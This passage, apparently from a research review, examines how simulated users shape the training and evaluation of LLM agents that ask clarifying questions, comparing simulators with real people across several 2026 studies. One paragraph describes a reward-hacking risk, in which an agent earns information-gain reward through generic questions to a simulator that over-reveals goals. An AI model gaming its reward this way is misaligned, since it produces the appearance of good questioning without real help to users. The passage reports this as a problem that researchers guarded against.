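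Tang and colleagues used these sessions to build a more realistic simulator, CalOp, which withholds the correct fact 48% of the time. But the participants had the true facts in front of them and could see a check of each plan, so CalOp imitates how much people say but not how often they are ignorant or wrong. In a separate check, only 1.1% of its answers were wrong or invented.

### What agents learn from a user who can answer anything

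CIGAsk's training shows how rewards can encourage questions. The agent's final answer earns a score between 0 and 1. When a request is ambiguous, the agent also gains 0.3 for asking about it or loses 0.3 for not asking, so asking is worth 0.6 more, whatever the user replies. The agent also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request. Before this training, the model never asked. Afterwards, it asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones.

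How often the agent learned to ask depended on the simulator. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model, the agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. Only one of the eight replies they checked from the small model matched the intent. A medium-sized model got all eight right, and the agent trained with it asked 86% of the time. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference is in the direction VOI predicts, since less reliable answers make questions less valuable.

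A simulator can also reveal too much. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded an agent when an exchange raised a model's estimated probability of the user's true goal. If the simulator revealed the goal in reply to any question, the agent could earn this reward with generic questions. To prevent this, they used a "strict" simulator that gives details only when the question is specific and relevant. The agent still learns that a good question gets a true answer, and the reward has no penalty for taking up the user's time.

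A fare agent trained with a perfect user would learn to keep asking until it was 95% sure, but with real users who are right 81% of the time, it should stop asking once it is 76% sure.

The scores have the same bias. With p = 0.7, a test with a perfect simulated user would give the fare question a value of 0.30, but its value with these real users is 0.11. If a person's reply is a noisy version of the simulator's, Blackwell's result implies that the simulated value is an upper bound on the real value in any decision.

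The bound on the net value also depends on the assumed cost of a question, which the designer has to choose because a simulator doesn't get tired. In a household-planning test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set it at 0.0005 to match earlier systems that ignored costs. At that cost, a fare agent with a perfect user would keep asking until it was 99.95% sure.

### What checks of realism leave out

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the simulator's verdicts with those of human judges and found agreement on 72 of 89. This check tested only whether the simulator accepts and rejects answers as a person would. Both the people and the simulator accepted most answers, so they would have agreed on about 62 of the 89 even if their verdicts were independent.

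No annotator answered a clarifying question, so the check doesn't show whether people would have known the answers, reported them correctly or given the same answers if asked again. The annotators had also read the intended meaning, so the check doesn't show what happens when someone has no intended meaning.

Other tests check whether a simulator seems human. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. But a simulator can sound human and still show more technical knowledge than real users do. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) found that one simulated user included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did. In one session, the real user complained that the screen wasn't updating, while the simulated user pointed out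 a programming mistake and proposed a fix.

Changing the prompt may not be enough to make simulated users resemble real ones. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, the default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The researchers tried asking for short messages and supplying real examples, but a classifier shown one real and one simulated session could still tell which was which at least 85% of the time.

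### The same tasks with real people

A few studies have given the same tasks and agent to both people and simulators. The largest, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and compared them with 31 simulators. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested an agent that controls a robot and can ask which object the user means.

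| Study and measure | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, tasks completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, tasks completed (US participants) | 45.2% | 50% |
| *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, tasks completed | 27 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Tang and colleagues, first plan feasible | 67.1% | 51.5% |
| Tang and colleagues, final plan feasible | 92.4% | 93.9% |

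In the study by Zhou and colleagues, most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than people did. Simulators tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, and they rarely got angry. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Four models trained to imitate users gave lower success rates than people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions.

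The 50% for Seshadri and colleagues comes from how they chose their tasks. They ran an agent five times on each task with a simulated user and picked three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%. The agent then succeeded with 39.0% of US participants on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, and with 30.8% on tasks where it had always failed. The difference on the always-failed tasks is probably partly chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

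Conversations with real and simulated users also failed for different reasons. In 45 failed conversations of each kind, Seshadri and colleagues traced 62.2% of the failures with real users to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. A simulator can therefore match the overall success rate without reproducing the failures that matter for testing how agents ask questions. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) argues that simulators should also reproduce which interactions fail and how.

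In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants also judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures to be successful. If those scores are correct, users would notice only about 30% of an agent's mistakes, whereas a simulator that checks every result against the true intent should catch nearly all of them. Some of the scores may be wrong, so the share of mistakes that users notice could be higher.

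None of these comparisons measures the value of asking, because none includes a group that the agent was not allowed to question. The researchers also decided in advance what the participants wanted and gave them written instructions. The participants could still misread these or leave something out.

### When the upper bound fails

Ask2Decide's first plans were feasible more often with people than with the ordinary simulator, possibly because people disclosed more facts per reply (1.36 compared with 1.24). The researchers had asked participants to answer only questions about a specific object, but some may have said more anyway. Many simulators cannot volunteer extra facts. CIGAsk's prompt lists a reply that combines several details as a bad example, and *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for database queries, reports that its simulator rarely reveals hidden knowledge unless a question targets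 it.

Suppose the fare agent is also 70% sure that the user wants a morning flight, and a wrong guess again loses 1. Asking a simulated user who answers only the fare question is worth 0.30. Asking a real user is worth 0.11 for the fare, plus 0.30 if they also correctly state their preferred time of day without being asked. Asking real users is then worth more on average if at least 64% of them do so.

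The bound can also fail if the simulated user's first message reveals more than a real user's would, because the bound holds only when the agent starts both conversations with the same belief. Suppose the simulated user's opening request leaves the agent 95% sure of the fare. A perfect answer is then worth only 0.05. A real user who writes less might leave the agent 70% sure, and their imperfect answer would be worth 0.11.

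A third exception occurs when the agent asks about something the simulator's background text doesn't cover. For example, if that text is a single sentence about fares and the agent asks about baggage, the simulator can only reply that the question is irrelevant, while a real traveller could say what they are bringing.

### Simulated users who make mistakes

Several research groups have tried to make simulated users less cooperative. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulates users who wander off topic or request services the agent can't provide. By design, these users still convey their true goal and the information needed to reach it. Other simulators have users who give flawed answers.

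| Simulated user | Faults included | Where the rates come from |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' inattentive user | Dismisses questions | Chosen by the researchers, from 20% to 90% |
| ClarifyMT-Bench and the benchmark by Ta and colleagues | Vague or contradictory replies | Chosen by the researchers, who assign each user a type |
| She and colleagues' rule-based user | Missing, outdated or conflicting facts | Chosen by the researchers, who apply each behaviour to every case |
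| PersonaCUABench | Invented details, some of which conflict with the task | A by-product of the prompt |
| COSHOP | Preferences not yet formed | Estimated from real people's purchases and ratings |
| CalOp | Short replies and withheld corrections | 161 replies from nine people |

None of these tests bases its rate of wrong answers on data from real people. Researchers could start with the 12% to 17% from the product search, but they would also have to decide how the errors recur. Choosing errors at random for each question would simulate only slips. To simulate a misreading, researchers should choose it once per user, before the conversation begins. For example, the prompts for 15 of every 100 simulated users could say that the user believes "refundable" means "can be changed".

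More realistic wording doesn't guarantee more realistic results. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of the simulator's behavior became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates matched people's less well.

### An adequate test

An adequate test needs real people, and the researchers must know what those people want without telling them just before the agent asks. For a question of fact, some participants could read an employer's travel policy several days earlier, while others never receive it. The researchers would know the right fare, but the participants might have forgotten it or never known it. For preferences, participants could spend their own money and choose between the two tickets at the end, with the full terms in front of them and the option to exchange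 their ticket for free.

The researchers would then assign people at random:

| Group | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | The agent books its best guess | The value of acting first, and how many mistakes people notice |
| Asked once | The agent asks, then books | The gain from the question |
| Asked again | The agent repeats the question later, in the same or different words | Slips, misreadings and changes of mind |
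| No agent | People choose on an ordinary booking page | What people choose when no agent has influenced them |

Comparing the final choices of the first two groups would show whether asking changed what people wanted on average. The researchers could also use Ask2Decide's twins and ask some people a question whose answer cannot affect the booking. If their choices still changed, the question itself must have influenced them.

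The planning experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closest to this design, but its participants had the requirements in front of them and did not have to live with the result.

A test like this needs more people than simulator results suggest. If asking raised correct bookings from 70% to 100%, about 20 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a rise to 81% would take about 240 per group, and showing that this gain exceeds the 0.05 penalty for asking would take about 800.

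Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach. Researchers would test many agents on simulated users, repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and check whether the agents' ranking stays the same. The comparison must include an agent that never asks. At p = 0.8, an agent that always asks scores 0.95 with a perfect simulated user, and one that never asks scores 0.80. With real users who are right 81% of the time, the agent that always asks scores 0.76 and drops to second place, behind the one that never asks.
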